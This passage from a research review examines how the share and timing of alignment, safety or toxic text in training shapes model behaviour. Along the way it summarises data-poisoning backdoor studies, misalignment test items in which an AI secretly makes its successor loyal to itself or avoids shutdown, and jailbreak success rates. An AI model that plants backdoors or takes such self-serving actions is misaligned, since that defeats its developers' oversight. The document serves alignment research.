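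For safety text, the first remedy would mean choosing fewer principles and illustrating each more often. The second could mean adding short statements of a principle to long stories that only imply it. Both are easy to test in a sweep. However, the experiments measured recall of facts, not behaviour, and discarding documents reduces variety, which may matter more for behaviour.

### Does the share or the count matter?

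The biography experiments suggest that recall depends more on the biographies' share of the mixture than on how many times the model sees each one. With a 40% share, the 70-million-parameter model recalled 40% of the facts after seeing each biography about 400 times, but with a 20% share it recalled almost none after 3,000.

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two in text-to-image models. The researchers varied the number of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones, and the size of the training set, then gave each model 10,000 prompts, most of them meant to elicit unsafe images.

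| Training images | Unsafe images | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |

The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs when they made up 1.2% of the training set and 26.2% when they made up 9.6%. With the share fixed at 1.2%, cutting the number of unsafe images to 12,100 made no statistically significant difference. The smallest training set gave a higher rate, possibly because it had too little variety.

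However, every model trained on 25.6 million images in total, counting repeats. Unsafe images therefore appeared about 310,000 times in training at a share of 1.2%, whether there were 96,000 distinct ones or 12,100, and about 2.5 million times at 9.6%. The main experiment shows that the number of distinct unsafe images matters little, but it cannot separate the effect of their share from the effect of how often they appeared, because the two rose together.

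The researchers trained another model to test whether the source's share of the mixture or the number of times a model sees the source better predicts unsafe outputs. They kept the share at 0.6% and trained for twice as long, which raised the rate of unsafe outputs only from 18.4% to 18.8%. A model with a share of 1.2% saw the source about as many times during the usual training, and its rate was 20.0%. This supports the share as the better predictor. But the two rates differ by only 1.2 percentage points, each has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, and the researchers trained only one model at 0.6%.

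These results also show that extrapolating from large shares can mislead. A straight line through the two largest training sets with unsafe images, at 5% and 9.6%, would predict 24.5% unsafe outputs for a model trained on none, but the measured rate was 16.6%. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off. It predicted that a share of 0.6% would raise the rate by 3.3 points over the baseline, close to the 2.7 points they measured in the extra model. The fit included results at zero and 1.2%, so this prediction fell between tested shares.

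### Where the count matters more

A fixed number of documents can sometimes be enough to teach a model a behaviour, regardless of the size of the training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. About the same number of malicious documents planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, too, the number of malicious documents predicted the attack's success better than their share of the data.

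This conflicts less with the biography experiments than it seems to. If a model and its training set both grow twentyfold, a fixed number of documents becomes 20 times rarer. According to the exponent Gu and colleagues measured, the larger model can learn facts about 32 times rarer, so the documents should still be frequent enough to learn. This can't fully explain the result, because Souly and colleagues also changed the amount of clean text without changing model size, and the number of documents still mattered most.

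In another fine-tuning experiment, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, mixed examples of compliance with harmful requests into datasets of 50, 100 or 200 examples. They scored how closely the changes in a model's parameters resembled those from purely harmful training. The share of harmful examples predicted this score better than their number did, explaining 92% to 97% of the variation compared with 61% to 76%.

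This experiment has the same limitation as the main experiment with images. Every model trained for 100 steps of 16 examples, so a larger share of harmful examples always meant more exposures to them. The analysis counted how many different examples there were, not how many times the model saw them. The score also measured the model's parameters, not attack success, although the two rose together in separate tests.

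| Study | Outcome | Training length | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Recall of random facts | Varied | Share |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Unsafe images | Fixed, except for one model | Share |
| Souly and colleagues | Response to a hidden trigger | Varied | Count |
| Bao and colleagues | Changes in parameters | Fixed | Share |

One likely reason the answers differ is competition from the rest of the training data. An unusual trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so training on clean text does little to change how the model responds to it. But when a model is prompted for a violent scene, the many harmless images it has also learned from could shape its response. The balance between violent and harmless images should therefore matter more than the number of either.

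Alignment documents face this kind of competition, since ordinary web text also describes how AI systems behave. Their effect may therefore depend on their share of the text about AI. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the added documents were 1% of the whole mixture but about 10% of the text about AI. If so, a developer with less web text about AI might need fewer alignment documents.

A developer could test share against count with four runs, using only unique safety text:

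| Run length | Safety share | Safety tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 0.25% | 25 million |
| 10 billion tokens | 1% | 100 million |
| 40 billion tokens | 0.25% | 100 million |
| 40 billion tokens | 1% | 400 million |

Each training length also needs a control run without safety text, because longer training could change behaviour by itself. If the effect depends on the number of safety tokens, the two runs with 100 million of them should differ from their controls by about the same amount. If it depends on the share, the two runs at 1% should show similar effects, as should the two at 0.25%. The runs would need several seeds and doses below the level where the effect stops growing, or all four could look the same.

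## What happens to behaviour when the share of alignment, safety or toxic text changes?

Only a few research groups have changed the amount of behaviour-related text in pretraining and then measured how the model behaves. This text made up about a tenth of a percent of all training data in some experiments and a quarter or more in others. The share alone does not determine how the model behaves, because the same documents can have different effects at different points in training, and an effect on the base model can shrink or even reverse after post-training.

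### About one percent of alignment documents

Tice and colleagues found a large effect in their 6.9-billion-parameter models, which differ mainly in the amount and kind of text about AI in their training data. In one question from their two-option test, the model has to design its successor. It can pass on the goals its developers specified or secretly make the successor loyal to its own goals. In every question, the misaligned action has some attraction, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown.

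The researchers drew 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each question, they generated synthetic documents about AI systems in similar situations, roughly 2,800 aligned and 2,800 misaligned. They drew another 1,503 questions from textbook chapters but generated no documents for them. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
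|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misaligned documents added | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Aligned documents added | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Text about AI removed, aligned documents added | 4.2% | 4.0% |

Aligned documents, at about 1% of the training text, lowered the rate by 36 percentage points on the questions with matching documents and by 34 points on the others. The model had therefore learned more than the answers to particular questions. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from texts about AI safety, and all the questions have the same two-option format, so the textbook questions test new situations of a familiar kind.

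The same amount of misaligned text had a much weaker effect. It raised the rate by 6 points on the questions with matching documents and made almost no difference on the rest.

Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points, less than half as much as adding aligned documents did, even though the filter discarded 9.3% of the pretraining text. The keyword filter discarded every document that named an AI company, used a term such as "large language models", or combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". Tice and colleagues accepted many false positives so that the filter would miss very little. Text actually about AI must therefore have made up less than 9.3% of the web data, and the aligned documents probably made up more than a tenth of all the text about AI that the model saw.

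### Why a token count does not settle the dose

Fiction lowered misalignment much less per token than aligned documents did. In a further experiment on the filtered data, the researchers replaced the aligned documents in midtraining with fiction. One collection had 881 million tokens of classic novels rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI companion. The other had 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special symbol. Both lowered misalignment less than the 500 million tokens of aligned documents did, even though the novels had more tokens.

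Tice and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the aligned documents resemble short articles and deal with the same high-stakes choices as the test. The second is that they are almost entirely about how the AI behaves, whereas novels are mostly plot and scenery. A developer therefore can't assume that a share that works for one collection of safety text will work for another.

The aligned documents also had a fairly narrow effect. On a personality test, base models trained on them scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but hardly differed on the five broad traits that psychologists usually measure, such as agreeableness. Post-training removed most of these differences.

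Token counts can also mislead because training doesn't always use every token. In pretraining the model learns to predict the whole document, but in instruction tuning developers usually train it only on the assistant's replies. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares documents about compassion towards animals with question-and-answer pairs of similar content. The model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, while the other learned from about 0.19 million, because the average reply had 74 tokens. Any difference between the two models could come from the format or from the 27-fold difference in relevant tokens.

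### The same documents early or late

Tice and colleagues also varied when the aligned documents appeared. One model received them throughout pretraining and midtraining. Another received them only in midtraining. A third received none until the end of midtraining, then trained on one billion more tokens, half from aligned documents and half repeated from midtraining. The last two models received the same 500 million synthetic tokens.

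The table gives the rate of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. The last column shows the rate when the prompt also described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Share of all base training | Base model | After post-training | With the extra prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
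| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 0.99% | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 0.09% | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Final stage only | 0.5 billion | 0.09% | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Among the base models, the smaller doses had the larger effects. Training on a tenth of the documents in the final stage brought the rate below 1%. After post-training, the model that had seen documents throughout did best, but the final-stage model was only 2 points behind. When the researchers repeated the comparison on text without the natural discussion of AI, the final-stage model did better, at 11.9% against 15.6%. These differences between single runs are too small to rank the models.

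The larger gap between the two models with half a billion tokens is harder to dismiss. Their average share was the same, and so was their token count. To tell them apart, one has to write the dose as a schedule. If training has several stages, with length Tₖ and a safety share of sₖ in stage k, then

safety tokens seen = s₁T₁ + s₂T₂ + …

The midtraining and final-stage models each trained on about half a billion tokens of the documents, which was 1% of about 50 billion tokens for the first and 50% of one billion for the second. The final-stage model trained on them later and at a much higher concentration, so the experiment can't show whether timing or concentration made the difference.

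The "throughout" and "midtraining only" models saw the same synthetic text in midtraining, but the "throughout" model had already seen another 5 billion tokens of synthetic text. This brought no improvement in the base models, where the rate was 9.2% for "throughout" and 6.0% for "midtraining only". After identical post-training, the rates were 13.2% and 24.2% respectively. The early documents may have made the behaviour more durable, but a developer who measured only base models would have concluded that they were useless.

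Misalignment rose during post-training in all three models that had seen aligned documents. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject. The safety examples in their post-training data mostly concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the documents and the test concern deception and power-seeking by AI systems. Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions did not cause a similar rise.

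For misaligned documents, timing changed even the direction of the effect:

| When the misaligned documents appeared | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Final stage only | 73.5% | 45.7% |

The late documents raised the base rate to 73.5%, so a ceiling can't explain the weak effect of the early ones. Compared with the model trained on no misaligned documents, the models trained on late ones were about 10 points more misaligned after post-training, but the model trained on them throughout was 8 points less misaligned.

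### How far to trust these numbers

The effect of aligned documents on the base models is far larger than any plausible noise. Tice and colleagues report standard errors of about one or two points, but these cover only variation from the wording and order of the questions, not variation between training runs. The results also come from one model size and from two-choice questions, which show little about how a model would act over a long task.

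The models also don't provide a dose curve, because the doses of zero, 0.5 billion and 5.5 billion tokens differ in timing as well as quantity. Tice and colleagues also tested the models every 2,000 steps during midtraining, or about every 84 million synthetic tokens at a 1% share. The rates usually reached their final level early on, which they take as some evidence that much less data would have been enough. But the learning rate was falling towards zero during midtraining, so later documents had less effect on the model whatever the dose.

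The benefit may also depend on how weak the rest of the training is. The researchers gave the same test to two public assistants of similar size that had never seen these documents. OLMo 2 chose the misaligned action in 17.3% of cases and OLMo 3 in 15.2%, about the same as the final-stage model. With the extra prompt, OLMo 2 chose it in 7.7% of cases, less often than any of the models that saw aligned documents alongside ordinary web text. Adding 1% of aligned documents to a training recipe like OLMo's might improve the result by much less than 20 points.

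### More toxic text and less toxic answers

An experiment by Li and colleagues, which added toxic forum posts to clean web text, suggests a possible explanation for the odd result with misaligned documents. They trained one-billion-parameter models at six shares of toxic text from 0% to 25%, with two random seeds per share. The experiment is one of the few to measure how behaviour changes with the share of a given type of text in pretraining, although its nonzero shares are far above 1%.

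Each model received 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains harmless and hateful statements about 13 groups of people, and RealToxicityPrompts contains sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective API, an automatic service, scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

Without further treatment, models became more toxic as the share of toxic text rose from 0% to 20%. Between the clean model and the model trained with 10% toxic text, toxicity rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

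The order reversed once the researchers tried to reduce the toxicity. Their main method, steering, began with training simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless text using the model's internal activations. They chose the 30 attention heads (small components of the network) where the classifiers were most accurate, and shifted the activations of those heads in the harmless direction while the model wrote. The table compares the clean model with the one at 10%. The loss is measured on ordinary web text, and a rise means the treatment made the model worse at predicting that text.

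| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean model | Loss | ToxiGen, 10% toxic text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Strong steering damaged the model trained with toxic text more than the clean model, so comparing the rows directly is slightly unfair. The advantage remains between models with similar damage. Weak steering took the model trained with toxic text to 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while strong steering took the clean model only to 19.8 at a loss of 2.88.

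Across all the doses, toxicity after steering fell until the share reached 10% and then rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. Ordinary post-training, whether by fine-tuning on example answers or by training on preferences, produced the same shape:

| Share of toxic text | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Preference training, ToxiGen | Preference training, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
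| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

A developer would choose a toxic share of zero if they looked only at base models, but 10% or 15% if they looked at models after preference training. With fine-tuning alone, the choice would hardly matter, because results vary by less than two points across the shares tested.

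Li and colleagues explain the benefit by how a network stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions to store them in, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. If vᵢ is the direction of concept i, with length one, they define its entanglement as

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

An entanglement value of 0 means one can shift the concept without affecting any other, and a value of 1 means it shares its direction with another concept. In toy networks with four internal dimensions, trained on 12 kinds of sequence, the rare kinds were the most entangled, and their entanglement fell sharply as they became more common. By this account, a model that has seen little toxic text has no separate direction for toxicity, so suppressing it also disturbs other concepts. The language model results fit this account, because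 the classifiers were more accurate on the model trained with 25% toxic text than on the one trained on clean text. The theory doesn't explain why toxicity after treatment rises again when the share of toxic text goes beyond 10% or 15%.

Toxic text in pretraining may also help models resist deliberate attacks, though the evidence is weaker. The attack tested was an automatic search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the model with 10% toxic text. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. Only 200 requests were tested, so the difference between the models under strong steering is only about one and a half standard errors.

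Tice and colleagues suggest that the misaligned documents in their experiment could have worked in the same way. A model that has seen many examples of misaligned AI may represent misalignment more clearly, which would give post-training an easier target. That would fit the result for the model that saw such documents throughout. The models that saw them late ended up worse than the baseline, so if the mechanism is real, it may need a long period of training to develop. The evidence for this comes from one run at each timing.

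### Rewriting harmful text instead of adding or removing it

If models benefit from knowing about harmful material, a developer could try to teach them about it without setting a bad example. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this at a large scale in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite harmful ones to explain the danger or the history. For example, a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the worst documents, with scores of 4 and 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then rewrote those dialogues as articles about ethics. They also inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful text so that the model would learn to predict the tag when its own writing became harmful.

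The success rate of harmful requests fell from 38.8% to 8.4% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. This result compares two complete recipes, so we can't tell from it how the rate changes with the share of any one ingredient. The rewritten text alone was more than 100 billion tokens, about 18 times as much synthetic text as any model in *Alignment Pretraining* received.

Several of the same researchers then studied when to add this material to training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Some models got the rewritten text and refusals from the start. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the run, or for all of it.

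They generated answers in two ways, by ordinary sampling and by a method they call SafeBeam. SafeBeam keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half that seem most likely to lead to the warning tag. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest rate of harmful answers.

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
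| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Under an optimised attack | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained without the safety material was the least safe, so leaving out harmful subjects altogether was again a poor strategy. Introducing the material early produced the clearest separation between safe and harmful text inside the model, especially when the data included warning tags. SafeBeam, which relies on that separation, mostly did best with an early start, while ordinary sampling, which doesn't use it directly, did better with a later one. As with toxic text and steering, a model's internal representation of harm seems to help most when a later method uses it.

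Sam and colleagues acknowledge that starting earlier also means more safety data, since the safety material was in the mixture for 600, 480, 240 or 0 billion tokens of training. They conclude that timing matters beyond quantity because more safety data did not consistently make the model safer. This does not quite follow, because safety could peak at a moderate amount of safety data, which would produce the same pattern even if timing had no effect. The response to toxic text also rose and then fell as the amount increased, with timing held fixed.

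A cleaner test would keep the amount of safety text fixed and vary when it appears in training. Suppose a developer has one billion tokens of safety text and trains for 500 billion tokens. Three runs could include the text at a 1% share in the first, middle or last fifth of training. A fourth could spread it over the whole run at 0.2%, and a fifth could leave it out. The first three would differ only in timing, and comparing them with the fourth would show whether concentration matters. All five would need the same post-training before the final measurement, since the results above suggest that early and late documents differ most in how much of their effect remains after post-training.

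### How far bad fine-tuning spreads

Pretraining text might also influence behaviour that appears only after further training. In emergent misalignment, a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Tice and colleagues tested whether aligned documents in pretraining protect against this and found that they did not.

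To study the effect of pretraining composition directly, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built an artificial language, which made it practical to pretrain a small model several times. Each prompt is a sequence of invented symbols with a label for the task. Every task has two valid answers. In the easiest task, the model can name either the last item of the sequence or the first. The researchers call one answer aligned and the other misaligned only so that they can track how a habit spreads, and neither answer is harmful.

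They pretrained four models in which the misaligned answer made up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples. They then trained each model to give the aligned answer on all 96 combinations of subject and task. After that, they retrained each one for eight steps on the misaligned answer in a single combination and counted misaligned answers in the other 95.

| Task used for the last step | Misaligned share of pretraining | Misaligned answers elsewhere | Relative to the retrained combination |
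|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 32.5% to 100% | 15% to 18% | 27% to 31% |
| Hardest | 32.5% | about 7% | about 20% |
| Hardest | 100% | about 15% | about 37% |

Changing the pretraining share made almost no difference on the easiest task, but on the hardest task, tripling it roughly doubled how far the bad habit spread, even though all four models had the same alignment training in between. The last column rules out the simplest explanation, that the retraining had worked better.

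Askin and colleagues think a model must have seen the misaligned answers to a hard task before it can generalise them. They stress that the result may not hold for natural language, where such an experiment would be extremely expensive. The shares tested are also too high to show what a change from 0% to 1% would do. But the experiment does show that two models can go through the same alignment training and still differ in how they respond to what comes after it.

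### When a few fine-tuning examples outweigh the dose

The widest range of doses comes from midtraining. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) continued training existing models with 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens. Alignment documents always made up half of the text, so the amount of alignment text varied up to a thousandfold while its share stayed the same.

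The documents describe a fictional world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. In one version the clerks follow a charter that gives priority to qualified crews that have had the least work, and in the other they choose the cheapest crew. After midtraining, each model went through general instruction tuning and then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which both principles would select the same crew, so the examples did not show why that crew was the right choice. The test used cases where the two principles conflict.

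With 190 million tokens of midtraining, the largest model usually followed the principle in its documents. It chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after documents about the charter, and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after documents about profit. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite principle reduced charter-following from 90% to 13% and profit-seeking from 92% to 46%.

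The same sensitivity appeared in all three models and at different midtraining doses. Changing the mixture of fine-tuning examples moved behaviour more than even large changes in the number of alignment documents. The documents did not change the behaviour of a model with 4 billion parameters at any of the three doses, up to 50 million tokens.

This may help explain why the effect that Tice and colleagues observed persisted. Their post-training examples dealt mostly with other kinds of harm and probably seldom contradicted the aligned documents. If even a small fraction had contradicted them, much less of the effect might have survived. The form of post-training also matters. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues found that charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning in which the model answered without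 written reasoning.

They also tested whether documents can teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates. The charter has seven clauses, but the fine-tuning examples required only five. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of those two clauses with plain descriptions of the same total length, so the content of the documents affected the result, as it did with the rewritten novels.

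Other developers report mixed results on whether these effects last through later training. Baines and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), in which training on documents about the company's written principles for its models improved behaviour in new situations, and the effect could persist through reinforcement learning. They also cite OpenAI work in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear once models learned to reason at length. The experiments by Baines and colleagues mostly used one random seed per condition and an invented task, so the exact percentages could easily change in a more realistic setting.

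How a developer measures behaviour can matter as much as the share of data being tested. The two versions of the largest model chose the charter's crew 90% and 13% of the time, yet they gave nearly the same answers in conversation. Both could recite the charter, including the clauses that fine-tuning had left out, and both stated a preference for following rules over making a profit. A sweep based on the models' self-reports would have shown almost no difference between them.

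## Can behaviour be predicted from the shares as loss is?

If behaviour responded to the shares as smoothly as loss does, a developer could fit a curve to a few small runs and use it to choose how much safety text to include. Most experiments on behaviour compare only two or three doses, so most of that curve is unmeasured. Measuring the rest is harder than it is for loss, because a propensity is a different kind of number and because methods of measuring it can give conflicting results.

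### Why a rate is harder to fit than a loss

A rate of misaligned choices lies between 0 and 1, so the same change in points can mean different things. A fall from 45% to 40% removes a ninth of the misaligned choices, while a fall from 9% to 4% removes more than half. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), the two changes are about 0.2 and 0.9. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for models that misbehave after fine-tuning, allows for the upper limit by dividing each change by the room left above the starting rate:

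rescaled change = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

By this measure, a rise from 45% to 51% uses 11% of the available room, and a rise from 90% to 96% uses 60%.

A rate is also noisy. A rate p measured on N independent questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). At a rate of 45%, that is about 1 percentage point for 2,671 questions and 3.5 points for 200. More questions reduce this error but not the variation between training runs. Sampling answers at random adds further noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) ran one safety benchmark five times on the same model, and the results varied enough that a lucky or unlucky run could have changed the paper's interpretation.

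The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the training data. On Tice and colleagues' test, Llama 2 7B, an older public assistant, chose the misaligned action 44.1% of the time with bare instructions, but 18.8% when the prompt described it as helpful, honest and harmless.

When models answer in free text, another model usually scores the answers, and researchers choose a cut-off below which an answer counts as misaligned. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five cut-offs to the same scores. The average reduction in misalignment from one kind of training ranged from 1.6 to 6.7 points, although at least 96% of the runs showed a reduction at every cut-off. The direction of an effect can therefore be much more certain than its size, which a dose curve depends on.

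### Three scores for the same question

Suppose a question offers an aligned and a misaligned answer, to which the model gives probabilities Pₐ and Pₘ. A developer could record any of these scores:

choice = 1 if Pₘ > Pₐ, and 0 otherwise

d = ln Pₐ − ln Pₘ

bits per byte = −log₂ Pₐ / (length of the aligned answer in bytes)

The rate of misaligned choices is the average of the first score over all questions, and it does not measure how close each decision was. If the log-probability difference d rises from −3 to −0.1, the model has changed a great deal but still chooses the misaligned answer. A further rise to 0.1 switches its choice to the aligned answer. Both changes show up in d. Between these two answers, the probability of the misaligned one is 1/(1 + eᵈ).

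The difference is also less affected by position bias than the misalignment rate is. Small models often favour whichever option comes first, so Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders. Suppose the bias adds b to the log-probability of the first option, and v is the model's preference for the aligned answer without the bias. Then d is v + b in one order and v − b in the other, and the average is v. But if b is larger than v, the model picks the first option both times, which gives a misalignment rate of 50%. A small proxy could therefore stay at 50% at every dose of safety text while its preference steadily changed.

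In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues measured bits per byte instead of accuracy. They scored the text of the correct answer for question answering, and a human-written response for mathematics and code. The score is smooth because it sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, each of which can shift slightly as the model changes. There is no pass-or-fail cut-off, so even a proxy that can't solve a single problem gets an informative score.

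A higher probability on the correct answer usually suggests that an ability has improved, but it isn't enough to show that a propensity has, because the probability of the bad answer may have risen too. The invented example below uses answers of 200 bytes.

| Model | ln Pₐ | ln Pₘ | Bits per byte, aligned answer | Probability of the misaligned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −59.8 | −60.0 | 0.43 | 45% |
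| With documents about misaligned AI | −50.0 | −49.8 | 0.36 | 55% |

The documents have made the model better at predicting any text about AI dilemmas. Its bits per byte on the aligned answer improve by 16%, but it now picks the misaligned one.

### Which measures small models predict well

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how well small models predict which training data will be best for a larger one. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to one billion parameters, with three random seeds each. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that scored higher with small models also scored higher with billion-parameter models. Using average scores on ten multiple-choice tests, models with 150 million parameters predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes, most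 of which predicted loss first and then accuracy from loss, were no more efficient than ranking the datasets at a single small size.

At most of the small model sizes, the probability assigned to the correct answer predicted the winner at least as well as accuracy did. On two programming tests, using this probability instead of accuracy raised the rate of correct predictions from near chance to about 80%.

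Two of their other results are less encouraging for propensities. First, the combined probability of all the options, right and wrong, did about as well as the probability of the right one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the combined probability may reflect how much text on the subject the model was trained on. That is useful for predicting science scores, but it could hardly distinguish documents about good AI behaviour from documents about bad AI behaviour, because they share a subject. Second, measures that penalise probability on wrong answers behaved like accuracy, catching up with the simpler measures only as the small runs approached the target's compute. One of these is the correct answer's fraction of the probability on all options, which for two options is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The measures that small models predict best therefore leave out the comparison between options that defines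 a propensity.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the difference between tests by their ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and the noise is the variation in a model's score over its last few checkpoints, both divided by the average score. Across tests, this ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often small models correctly predicted the better dataset. The table compares the usual score with bits per byte, and its last two columns show how often models with 150 million parameters predicted the winning dataset at one billion parameters.

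| Test | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Right choices, usual score | Right choices, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (Python) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| SocialIQA (social reasoning) | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55% | 80% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| Average of 30 tests | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

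The gain in mathematics should be interpreted cautiously. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models could predict which datasets would lead the large model to assign a higher probability to correct solutions, but were barely better than chance at predicting which datasets would help it solve more problems. A developer who redefines an outcome to make it predictable can therefore end up predicting something other than what matters.

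Misalignment rates may have a better signal-to-noise ratio than many tests of ability. They ranged from 1% to 74% among the base models of Tice and colleagues, but the noise is unknown because the runs were not repeated. The signal also depends on the design of the sweep. Baniecki and colleagues found that a common-sense score varied a fifth as much among mixtures near the natural shares as among extreme ones. Averaging a model's last few checkpoints reduces noise without extra training. Heineman and colleagues found that it raised the proportion of right choices on the 30-test average by 2.4 points.

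### Many curves through two doses

Dose-response studies in medicine commonly use a few families of curve. If s is the share of safety text and y₀ the misalignment rate without any, they are

linear: y = y₀ − b·s

Emax: y = y₀ − E·s/(s + m)

logistic in log dose: y = y₀ − E / (1 + exp(−h(ln s − ln m)))

E is the largest drop any dose can produce, m is the dose that produces half of it, and h sets how abruptly the effect increases with dose. When h is 1, the logistic curve is the same as the Emax curve.

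In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the rate was about 45% without alignment documents and 9% at a share of about 1%. A straight line through these points predicts 41% at a share of 0.1%, a drop of 3.6 points. An Emax curve that levels off at 5% predicts 26% at the same share, because E is then 40 points and m must be 0.11% to give the 36-point drop at 1%.

The table also includes a logistic curve with h = 2 and the exponential form from Ye and colleagues' mixing law. All the curves except the straight line level off at 5%.

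| Share of safety text | Linear | Exponential | Emax | Logistic, h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 41% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 0.25% | 36% | 27% | 17% | 31% |
| 0.5% | 27% | 18% | 12% | 17% |
| 1% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2% | impossible | 5% | 7% | 6% |

Every column fits the two observed doses perfectly. Even a developer who was sure of the Emax family would have to guess the floor. The prediction at a dose of 0.1% is 32% with a floor of 0 and 16% with a floor of 8%.

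One more dose wouldn't be enough to tell the curves apart. A measured rate of 41% at a dose of 0.1% would rule out this Emax curve, but not the straight line or the logistic curve. A dose of 0.5% would clearly separate those two, but the exponential and logistic curves nearly coincide there. The logistic curve has four unknowns (y₀, E, m and h), so fitting it takes at least four different doses, including zero, and checking it takes a fifth. A sixth dose at 2% would help to locate the floor.

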